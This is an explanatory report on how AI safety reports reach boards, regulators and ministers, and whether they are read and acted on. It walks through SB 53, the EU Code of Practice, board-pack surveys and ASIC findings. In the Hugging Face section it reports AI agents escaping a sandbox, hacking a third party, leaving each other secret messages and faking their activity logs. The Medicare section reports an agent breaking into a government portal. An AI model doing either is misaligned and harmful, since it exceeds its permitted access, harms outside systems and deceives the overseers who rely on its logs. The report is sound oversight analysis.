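# Whether AI safety reports to boards, ministers and regulators are read and acted on

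## What the reports are and what "read and acted on" means

In an AI safety report, a developer describes its AI model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. Large developers now write several kinds. They publish some on their websites and send others to their own directors, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models) or the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Some of the findings then pass from these recipients to ministers and legislators.

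Little is known about whether boards, ministers and regulators read the AI safety reports they receive or act on them. No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have published a figure for how many of these reports their recipients read. Anyone who says that boards study them closely, or that regulators leave them unread, is inferring it from indirect evidence. Such an inference requires a clear idea of what the reports are and what counts as reading and acting on one.

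### The documents

The best-known report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, test results and safeguards. It has no single addressee; customers, researchers and journalists use it, and officials can too. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release such a model, and lets them do so in a system card (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, AGORA's database copy of the law).

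A company risk report assesses a developer's models together as of a given date. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Much of the content overlaps with Anthropic's system cards, but the report adds an overall judgment of how large the remaining risk is and why the company believes the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company can also use the report to signal that it regards risk across the whole industry as unacceptably high even while it goes ahead itself. The reports are long, and the one for August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

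The European counterpart is the Model Report, which goes to a regulator, the AI Office. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, submit the report when they put one of the most advanced models on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

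California's catastrophic-risk summary, a confidential document sent to Cal OES, has a narrower subject. It covers the risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models, some of which the public may never have seen. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't easily see what Cal OES received.

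An incident report notifies an authority that a defined safety event has happened. Speed matters more than completeness in these reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives EU deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. California requires little more than the date, a short plain statement of what happened and the reason it qualifies. The EU requires more, including what, if anything, the company recommends that the AI Office do in response. The list of contents for a Model Report has no such item, so its reader has to work out what decision, if any, the report calls for.

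Directors receive a board pack, the set of papers for a meeting. A safety paper in it may be a full risk report, a summary or a few lines in an executive's update, and it sits beside papers on finance, hiring and litigation. Directors may be asked to approve a safety report or only be told of a decision already made, and at Anthropic the same kind of report can serve either purpose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its systems add little to the danger already posed by other developers' systems. In April 2026 Anthropic added a requirement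 to brief the Trust regularly, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why overseers want them

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they run the tests, keep the logs and see how the models behave in internal use before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) holds that the leading laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. It says a government can use that information to check the AI products it buys, design policy and decide where to direct its limited enforcement staff.

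Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe the same gap as an information deficit between industry and government. As an example of its effects, they point out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They want reporting to raise awareness of risks, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough insight into the technology to respond. The EU chapter's drafters expected much the same benefit, writing in their statement on the final text that the AI Office would receive "unique information" about how companies manage risk.

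The history that Bommasani and colleagues cite gives this argument some support. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Tobacco firms confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. In both industries, companies had this knowledge years before governments acted on it.

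Directors are in a similar position with their own company. They oversee the managers but do not run the evaluations, and most of what they learn comes from people with a product to release. The Safety & Security Chapter is meant to correct for this. A signatory can meet its requirement on responsibilities by, among other things, giving a board committee oversight of risk and giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

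None of this establishes that disclosure works. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency often insufficient without independent verification, and they concede that its effects are diffuse and hard to measure. The case for reporting to overseers depends on the recipients taking in the information and being able to act on it. This process can be divided into four steps.

### Four steps, and the evidence for each

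The first step is for the report to arrive, meaning that it is somewhere the addressee can open it. This is a stricter test than whether the developer sent it to the right organisation. The usual evidence is a delivery log, such as an upload receipt, an entry in a register or a distribution list for a board pack. A log shows when and where a report was delivered, but not whether a particular person opened it. Sometimes there is no delivery to log, since the EU chapter lets a company give the AI Office access through a public web link. A report can also reach an agency without reaching the official who decides, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

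The second step is reading, which means that the addressee gets through enough of the text to reach the findings relevant to their responsibilities. "Enough" has to be defined before reading can be measured. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the executive summary of findings starts on page 9 and the next part starts on page 13. A director could read the summary in ten minutes, but the whole document would take about six hours at two minutes a page.

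Software for distributing board papers can record when a reader opened a file and for how long. These records are better evidence that someone didn't read a report in full than that someone did. If a director had no other copy, a single four-minute session rules out a reading of all 186 pages, but a six-hour session may only mean that the file was left open on an unattended screen. Reading a printed copy leaves no record, so a blank log is weak evidence that nobody read the report. Sometimes an adviser reads the full report and gives a minister a one-page briefing, in which case the adviser should be counted as having read the report and the minister as having read only the briefing.

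The third step is understanding. A reader has understood a report when they can state its main conclusion, how confident the developer is in it, and what would overturn it. The Model Report makes understanding easier to check because the company must write down the conditions under which its justification fails. An official who can name those conditions has understood the part that matters most for oversight.

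Short of a test, the best evidence that people have read a report is the questions they ask. Someone who asks why a risk estimate assumes that monitoring will catch a certain kind of sabotage has probably followed the argument, whereas anyone could ask "Are we comfortable with this?" without reading the report. Even a sharp question is imperfect evidence, since a member of staff may have drafted it. Silence may mean confusion, agreement or a full agenda.

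Outside reviewers leave much clearer evidence that they have read a report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the section of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, restated the company's case step by step and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is about as strong as documentary evidence of reading and understanding gets. But it is evidence only about METR, which also had non-public material, and doesn't show what any director took from the same section.

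An argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true, but a hurried director could easily take METR's verdict to mean that the risk was high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this distinction in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), writing that METR questions the method of Anthropic's risk reporting but affirms that the risk is low.

The last step is action, which means that the addressee, or someone with authority to act for the addressee, makes a decision on a finding in light of the report. They may delay a release, order more tests, demand further information or change a rule. They may also decide to change nothing, as long as somebody considered the finding and gave a reason. If such decisions did not count, a report with reassuring results could never count as acted on, and a regulator could improve its score by intervening needlessly. "The board accepted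 the finding, saw no need to alter the release date because the new safeguard was already in place, and will look again in March" counts as action, while "The board noted the report" does not, because it gives no reason for leaving things unchanged.

The evidence for this step is a decision record, a dated note of what the addressee decided on a finding, who decided it, why and with what deadline. It is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but it doesn't prove that the report influenced the decision, because the addressee may have decided before the report came. It also doesn't prove that anyone carried out the decision.

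Evidence that a later step happened is generally evidence that the earlier ones did too. For example, a precise question about page 60 makes it very likely that somebody received the report and read that page. Evidence of an earlier step does not show that the later ones happened, and delivery logs, usually the easiest evidence to collect, are the least useful for assessing the other three steps.

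The steps also require different qualities in the addressee. Kolt and colleagues list four that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, governance capacity and independence. Technical competence, the ability to analyse what the developer reports, is needed for the third step. Governance capacity, which includes the legal authority to respond, is needed for the fourth, as is the independence to use that authority impartially. If an agency had excellent analysts but no power to act, its reports would all stop after the third step.

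### An invented example

Suppose that 90% of reports arrive. Addressees read 50% of those that arrive, understand 60% of those they read, and act on 40% of those they understand. These figures are made up and describe no real board or regulator. The share that completes the route is the product of the four:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.108, or about 11%.

| Step | Share that passes, of those still on the route | Left out of 1,000 reports | Share completing the route if this step alone rose to 100% |
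|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 90% | 900 | 12% |
| Reading | 50% | 450 | 21.6% |
| Understanding | 60% | 270 | 18% |
| Action | 40% | 108 | 27% |

Roughly nine reports in ten drop out, though none of the four figures looks disastrous on its own. The table also shows why it helps to find the weakest step before spending money on any of them. Perfect delivery would raise the share of reports acted on by barely one percentage point. Perfect delivery, reading and understanding together would raise it only to 40%, because addressees would still act on just two in five of the reports they understood.

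Multiplying the shares works only if each one is a share of the reports that completed the previous step. Suppose a survey tests every addressee, including those who never opened the report, and finds that 27% understand it. That figure already includes the losses from delivery and reading. An analyst who used it instead of the 60% would count those losses twice and calculate that under 5% of reports complete the route, less than half the true share.

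The last column of the table is probably also optimistic, because it assumes that new readers would resemble the existing ones. People who read a technical report unprompted are likely to be those best able to follow it. If the new readers understood only 30% of what they read, getting every delivered report read would raise the total to about 16%, rather than the 21.6% in the table.

For the last two steps, counting findings often makes more sense than counting reports. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, on the danger of models acting on goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. A board could accept seven of the claims, misread the eighth and ask for no further work on any of them. A single entry for the whole report would not show this.

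## Tracing a report to the person meant to receive it

A safety report rarely goes straight from its author to its addressee. Evaluators write up their results, an executive approves a version, a compliance officer sends it, someone at an agency receives it, and an adviser decides how much of it the minister sees. Any of them can shorten the report, delay it or hold it back, often for a good reason. Finding out whether it reached the addressee therefore requires first knowing who was supposed to handle it.

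This route is easiest to draw backwards, starting from a named addressee. "The Australian government" is too vague, because an email can reach the government days before it reaches the minister. For each handover, the diagram should give the date, the two people involved and the version that changed hands. It should also note whether the sender could shorten, delay or withhold the report, and under what rule. The version matters because the distribution list for a board pack may imply that a director received the 186-page report when they received only a two-page summary.

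The drawing also needs the date the event or test took place and the date the developer learned of it. A long gap between the two is a failure of detection, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed. Delivery starts once the developer knows, as do most legal deadlines.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send Cal OES its catastrophic-risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

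Outsiders can't easily tell whether a summary is late. One that arrives after six months is late under the default schedule but on time if the developer gave written notice of a six-monthly one, so an investigator needs that notice as well as the upload receipt. A missing summary may mean that the developer made no assessment in that period, since the duty covers only assessments it has made. The developer also largely decides how short a summary is, because the statute doesn't list what one must contain.

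Developers file these summaries through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The need-to-know rule limits who inside the agency can open them. The law lets Cal OES or the Attorney General pass incident reports and certain employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report, which will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The statute therefore gives state legislators no way to find out what developers have reported about their internal models.

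Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A developer must notify Cal OES within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that may be the police or a public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The most urgent warning may therefore be missing from the Cal OES log when it is first given. The log could also have gaps in future if Cal OES designates a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute, which it may do even if that rule doesn't require developers to tell California anything.

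A developer that fails to send a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments cut this maximum from $10 million. The same amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, which excluded the outside readers most likely to notice a missing summary.

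Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in two other states, with New York passing the RAISE Act and Illinois passing SB 315. A company that operates in all three states still needs a separate diagram of the reporting route for each, because similar frameworks can have different recipients, triggers or deadlines. California's route may also change. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information as one of the design choices the state makes at the start of implementation.

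### The European Union

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a company that signs it to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. It must explain why it judges the risks acceptable and describe the model and its expected uses, all relevant evaluation results, and the safeguards and their limitations. It must also attach available reports from outside evaluators and mention anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique.

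A company can, however, deliver most of the Model Report up to 15 business days late without breaking the Code, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider risk picture. For the first three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe but not the test results, sample outputs and outside reports it needs to check that argument. An investigator should log the interim and full reports separately, because an entry reading "Model Report received" could refer to either.

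Internal approvals can delay updates. The company must provide an updated report within five business days of a "confirmed" update, which the Code defines as one that has received the required internal approvals. The five days start when the last executive signs, so an executive who takes a month to sign can delay the report by a month without the company missing that deadline. Before then, the Code requires only that the company finish the update in a reasonable time. The limits are firmer in two cases. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

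The table below gives the deadline for reporting an incident, by kind of harm. An initial report can leave out the root-cause analysis. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | What can lawfully hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summary on internal use | Cal OES | Every three months | Another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
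| SB 53 incident report | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | Nothing, if the event meets the definition |
| SB 53 warning of imminent danger | An appropriate authority | 24 hours from discovery | Nothing |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
| EU Model Report update | AI Office | Five business days from internal approval | A slow internal approval; up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
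| EU incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days (serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure), 5 (serious cyber breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) from learning of the model's involvement | Exceptional circumstances |

### Inside the company

SB 53 and the Code set more detailed rules for reporting to officials than to directors. The only reports that SB 53 requires companies to share with directors come from employees. A large developer must run an anonymous channel for staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and at least once a quarter it must share their disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a disclosure with a director accused in it. The employee gets a monthly update on the company's investigation and so can notice if it stalls,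 which few people who write safety reports can do.

The EU Code gives boards a role in oversight but is less specific about which documents they receive. To satisfy the Code's measure on responsibilities, a company can, among other things, make someone such as the head of internal audit responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that its risk management is adequate. This gives directors a source of information other than the executives who run research and products. The measure does not require the company to give directors the Model Report.

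The rest depends on each company's policy. At Anthropic, the two executives who approve each Risk Report also control when it leaves management, so the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision the executives have already made.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that few other companies have published a route this definite. It scores the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each score. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

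The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve companies would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest in the four areas that Stelling and colleagues assessed. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can copy governance practices from other industries.

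The detailed scores show that an outsider could trace little of a report's internal route. Only Anthropic, at 75%, documented a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision on a release or could veto it.

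Stelling and colleagues stress that these scores measure written commitments. A company could brief its directors every week without mentioning it in its framework. The scores also describe the policies as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Still, a director at a low-scoring company can't use the published framework to show that a report should have reached the board. They would need an internal rule, such as a committee charter that names the reports the committee must receive.

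### The Hugging Face intrusion

A report may be missing because nobody owed it, because the sender was late, or because someone along the route held it up. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If nobody owed the report, only a change in the law or the company's policy will produce the next one, and better inboxes and faster approvals won't help. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 illustrate the distinction.

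In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated environment to the outside. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

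California's incident duty looks as though it was written for such an event. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them plainly don't fit:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results. Nobody has reported any injury.
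- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The reported harm was far below the law's thresholds for casualties and property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but again without reported injuries.

The remaining category, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deception of the developer.

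The California Legislature's text excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard when the models were after the answers to an exam. Cal OES's reading may well be right, but the wording supports it less clearly than the press coverage suggests.

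Legislators had created much of this gap deliberately. According to the California Legislature analysis, amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. A Cal OES spokesperson defended this to Mission Local, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The EU Code has a wider category, serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days even if nobody is hurt. A similar intrusion within the Code's scope would probably be reportable.

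On Cal OES's reading, the absence of an SB 53 report on the intrusion is not evidence that delivery failed. An analyst calculating what share of incident reports arrive should leave the intrusion out of the total and count it separately as a limit on what the law covers. Officials may also have learned of the intrusion another way, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

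This makes an empty incident log very hard to interpret. It could mean that no incidents occurred, that incidents fell below the threshold, or that developers broke the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of public disclosures is no more reassuring. In July KQED named Meta among the developers that had not revealed any similar event, but by early September Meta had publicised its own incidents.

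Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's August proposal that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers learn of intrusions sooner, but Cal OES would not receive more reports unless the Legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident.

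### The Medicare notification

The second incident began on 18 June 2026, or 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. The minister responsible later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct how the news travelled. They are an unusually complete public record of a warning about AI moving from a developer to a head of government's office.

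| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | Nobody, though the notice had arrived | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team | Its daily check of that inbox |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | The agency told it after confirming the flaw |
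| 17 September | The minister, Katy Gallagher, and her advisers | The agency's security chief briefed the advisers at a regular catch-up |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office | The minister's office passed it on |

News of the breach reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after it happened. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. OpenAI then held the information for at least 29 days, and the government took another nine to pass it to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI accounts for about three-quarters of the 38 days in which somebody knew and the office did not.

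Sending the email to that inbox was a mistake, but it added fairly little to the delay. The address was for security tips from the public, and Gallagher admitted that it attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email. A direct call to the head of security might have saved most of that time, but the notice would still have been about four weeks late.

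It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to give notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which suggests that no general duty existed. But he also apologised for the delay, saying "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The notice was late by the standard the company now accepts, and it would also have missed official deadlines elsewhere. Counting from 12 August, the EU's five days for a serious cyber breach would have ended on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August.

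Tom's Hardware points to a possible explanation in OpenAI's disclosure policy, which puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. The policy may explain why the breach was missing from the six incidents OpenAI published on 16 September. It doesn't explain the silence towards Services Australia, because it concerns what the company tells the public. A developer can have good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw out of the news, but the system's owner has to know about it to repair it.

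Government officials spent most of the nine days checking the report and waiting for the next person up. The cybersecurity team took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, which is reasonable for an inbox that receives hoaxes. It rated the incident "low" in impact. Two days later, the security chief briefed the minister's advisers at a meeting that was already scheduled. The minister asked for an urgent formal meeting the same day, so she evidently didn't regard the matter as routine. Her office took another two days to tell the Prime Minister's office.

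The message also became more reassuring as it was passed up. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted data, but said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The submission that Gallagher's office circulated on 18 September stated that there was no evidence that patient records, personal information, "credentials or data were accessed, altered or deleted". Read literally, this contradicts the email, because program files and settings are data. The drafter may have meant only patients' data, but a minister who saw only that sentence would have thought the model had done less than OpenAI had already admitted.

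The report's route did not include Australia's AI Safety Institute, an obvious recipient that had been set up earlier in the year. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on verifying and containing the breach. The minister's representative suggested advising the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the security chief soon afterwards. The agency had treated the incident as an ordinary cyber vulnerability, so it had told the cyber authorities first, and the government's AI specialists heard nine days after the email arrived.

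Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," he said. This change should shorten the 29 days OpenAI took, but not the nine days the government took. To shorten the government's delay, Services Australia would need a rule to send any notice from an AI developer, marked as unverified, to the minister's office and the AI Safety Institute the day it arrives.

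## Checking whether a board has read its papers

Directors receive a safety report with the other papers in the board pack, usually a few days before the meeting. The most detailed figures on how much of the pack they read come from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body for company secretaries and similar staff, and Board Intelligence, which sells board-reporting services. The figures cover organisations of all kinds, with none given separately for AI developers.

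*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) puts the average board pack at 220 pages in 2025, 27% longer than in 2019. Directors still spend about four hours reading before each meeting, though Pantelides calls that figure anecdotal. Among respondents, 63% were not confident that their board had fully read and digested its pack, and 54% compared the key messages to needles in a haystack.

Over eight years, 1,857 governance professionals and directors at 1,676 organisations responded through a self-assessment tool and a cost calculator that the institute and Board Intelligence developed together. The sample was not random, and organisations that are happy with their board papers have little reason to assess them, so the results probably overstate dissatisfaction. Pantelides, the principal author, is also senior director for brand and content at Board Intelligence, which sells help with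 board papers and so benefits from evidence that existing ones are bad.

The 63% is easy to misuse because it measures respondents' confidence, not how much directors read. A company secretary who compiles the pack can only guess what directors did with it at home. "Fully" is also a strict standard, since a respondent could truthfully say that directors hadn't fully read the pack if they skipped one appendix. The figure does show that many people close to boards doubt that directors finish their papers.

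Two other surveys had similar results, but Board Intelligence co-produced both, so they are less independent than they look. Board Agenda reported in 2017 that 74% of governance professionals thought their packs were bigger than necessary, and that packs at the largest organisations averaged more than 250 pages. *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) covers an American survey in which half of organisations had heard from directors in the past two years that their materials were too long.

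### The claim that almost half goes unread

Board Intelligence has also claimed that almost half of the average board pack goes unread. The claim comes from an earlier study with Cambridge Judge Business School, described in van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters*. The study put directors' average reading time at just under four hours, and more than half of respondents had packs of at least 200 pages. Van Gaver assumed, from the company's advisory work, that someone reading for comprehension manages at most 30 pages an hour, or 120 pages in four hours. The average pack in 2025 was 220 pages, so 100 pages, or 45%, would go unread.

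Nobody in the study observed a director leaving a page unread. Of the 50 people sampled, 36 (72%) were company secretaries and only five (10%) were non-executive directors, meaning directors who are not also managers. Most of the answers about reading time therefore presumably came from people who send out board packs. Van Gaver calls all the data statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for respondents who don't know the answer.

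The result also depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. Pantelides estimates that a 220-page pack would take 7 to 20 hours to read, a rate of 11 to 31 pages an hour. The table shows the result at her slowest speed, at van Gaver's, and at the speed a director would need to finish the pack in four hours. The last column applies the same speeds to Anthropic's 186-page risk report for August 2026.

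| Assumed speed | Pages covered in four hours | Share of a 220-page pack | Time to read the 186-page risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pages an hour | 44 | 20% | About 17 hours |
| 30 pages an hour | 120 | 55% | About 6 hours |
| 55 pages an hour | 220 | 100% | About 3 hours 20 minutes |

Directors leave between none and four-fifths of the pack unread, depending on how fast they read. A director might read a familiar set of accounts at 55 pages an hour and a technical argument about model sabotage at 11.

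The risk report would not fit into an ordinary reading schedule at any of these speeds. At 30 pages an hour, a director who spent all four hours on it would reach page 120 and read nothing else for the meeting. If the company added the full report to an average pack, directors would have 406 pages to read, which would take about 13 and a half hours at that speed. Checking whether every director read all 186 pages is therefore unrealistic. A chair would learn more by checking whether they read the summary and the sections relevant to the decision they have to make.

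### What ASIC found in real board papers

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's companies regulator, had much better evidence than a survey for its *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019). It used compulsory powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents from seven large financial companies, including Australia's four biggest banks, and held 60 voluntary interviews with directors and executives. Non-financial risk includes lawbreaking, misconduct and failures of internal systems. Like AI safety, it is harder to measure than the risk in a loan book, and the companies had far cruder measures of it than of their financial risks.

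The boards' risk committees received an average of 293 pages per meeting, ranging from 137 at one company to 703 at another, split across 10 to 43 separate papers. One chair told ASIC that directors had recently received 900 pages for a round of committee and board meetings, and that 130 pages could have explained the issues. The packs were so dense that ASIC could not tell whether they were mainly meant to inform directors or to spare the writers from deciding what to leave out.

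The order of the material made things worse. One chief risk officer's report mostly covered the risks rated green before those over the limit. Other reports put key information in the appendices. With this kind of layout, the share of pages a director has read is a poor guide to what they know, because someone who read the first half carefully could find mostly good news.

ASIC also checked minutes from 2018 for signs of active oversight, such as directors asking questions, requesting more analysis or rejecting a proposal. It found such signs in 29% of the items that needed a decision and 32% of the others. Directors did not necessarily ignore the rest, since a routine approval may need no challenge and the minutes usually gave very little detail. ASIC concluded only that the minutes alone would not support an argument that directors were exercising active stewardship.

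Some of the clearest failures involved information that boards evidently had, so shorter papers would not have helped them much. At one company, a non-financial risk stayed outside the board's own limit for 30 months in a row. At one meeting of another board, management made three requests for approval that it should have brought to the board earlier. Each time, according to the minutes, the board "expressed concern" and approved the request anyway.

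The seven companies had just been through a royal commission into misconduct in their industry, so they may not be typical. But ASIC had picked large firms because it expected them to have mature procedures and the highest standards. A young AI company's board has had less time to build such procedures, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

### Four ways to check

A chair, company secretary or auditor has four main sources of evidence on whether a particular board has read its papers: records from the software that distributes them, the questions directors send before the meeting, the minutes, and interviews. Each can mislead in a different way.

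**Portal logs.** Most boards now receive papers through an online portal. Governance Intelligence reports that 97% of American organisations use a portal or similar platform, while Pantelides puts the share using a secure board portal at 56%. The time at which a director opened a paper is ambiguous evidence of reading, and directors can also game it. A director who knows that the company secretary checks the log can click through the pages while doing something else, or give an assistant the password.

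The upload time is more reliable, and directors can't manipulate it. Only 48% of the organisations in Pantelides's data always give directors their papers five working days before a meeting, and 17% rarely or never do. If a company uploads a 186-page report at six in the evening for a meeting at nine the next morning, it's safe to conclude that few directors studied it, whatever the log records.

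Comparing the time a director spends on different papers also helps. Suppose she regularly spends 40 minutes on the finance paper and two on the safety paper. Her habits, such as leaving files open, probably affect both figures, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. She may still have a good reason for the gap, such as a separate briefing on safety.

The chair can ask every director to send questions two days before the meeting and then compare them with the report. If the summary alone could have prompted all the questions, the board probably read only the summary. A question about a limitation that appears only on page 140 is better evidence that somebody read further.

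A good question is weaker evidence that a director has read the papers than it was a few years ago. Pantelides describes AI tools that can summarise a pack for directors and raise questions they may not have thought to ask. The law firm Ashurst warns that AI cannot replace genuine engagement with board materials, but a director who has not opened the pack can now use such tools to submit an excellent question about it. A chair can guard against this by asking the director, in the meeting, why the question matters and whether the answer was satisfactory. A smooth reply from management may also have been rehearsed, because company secretaries sometimes tell whoever wrote a paper in advance what the non-executives will ask.

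Minutes can make a board look less attentive than it was. Six of the seven risk committees that ASIC reviewed held closed sessions, usually with no managers present or only the chief risk officer, and directors valued these sessions highly. Two committees kept no minutes of them and two minuted only some sessions or parts of them, so the record may be missing the frankest questions.

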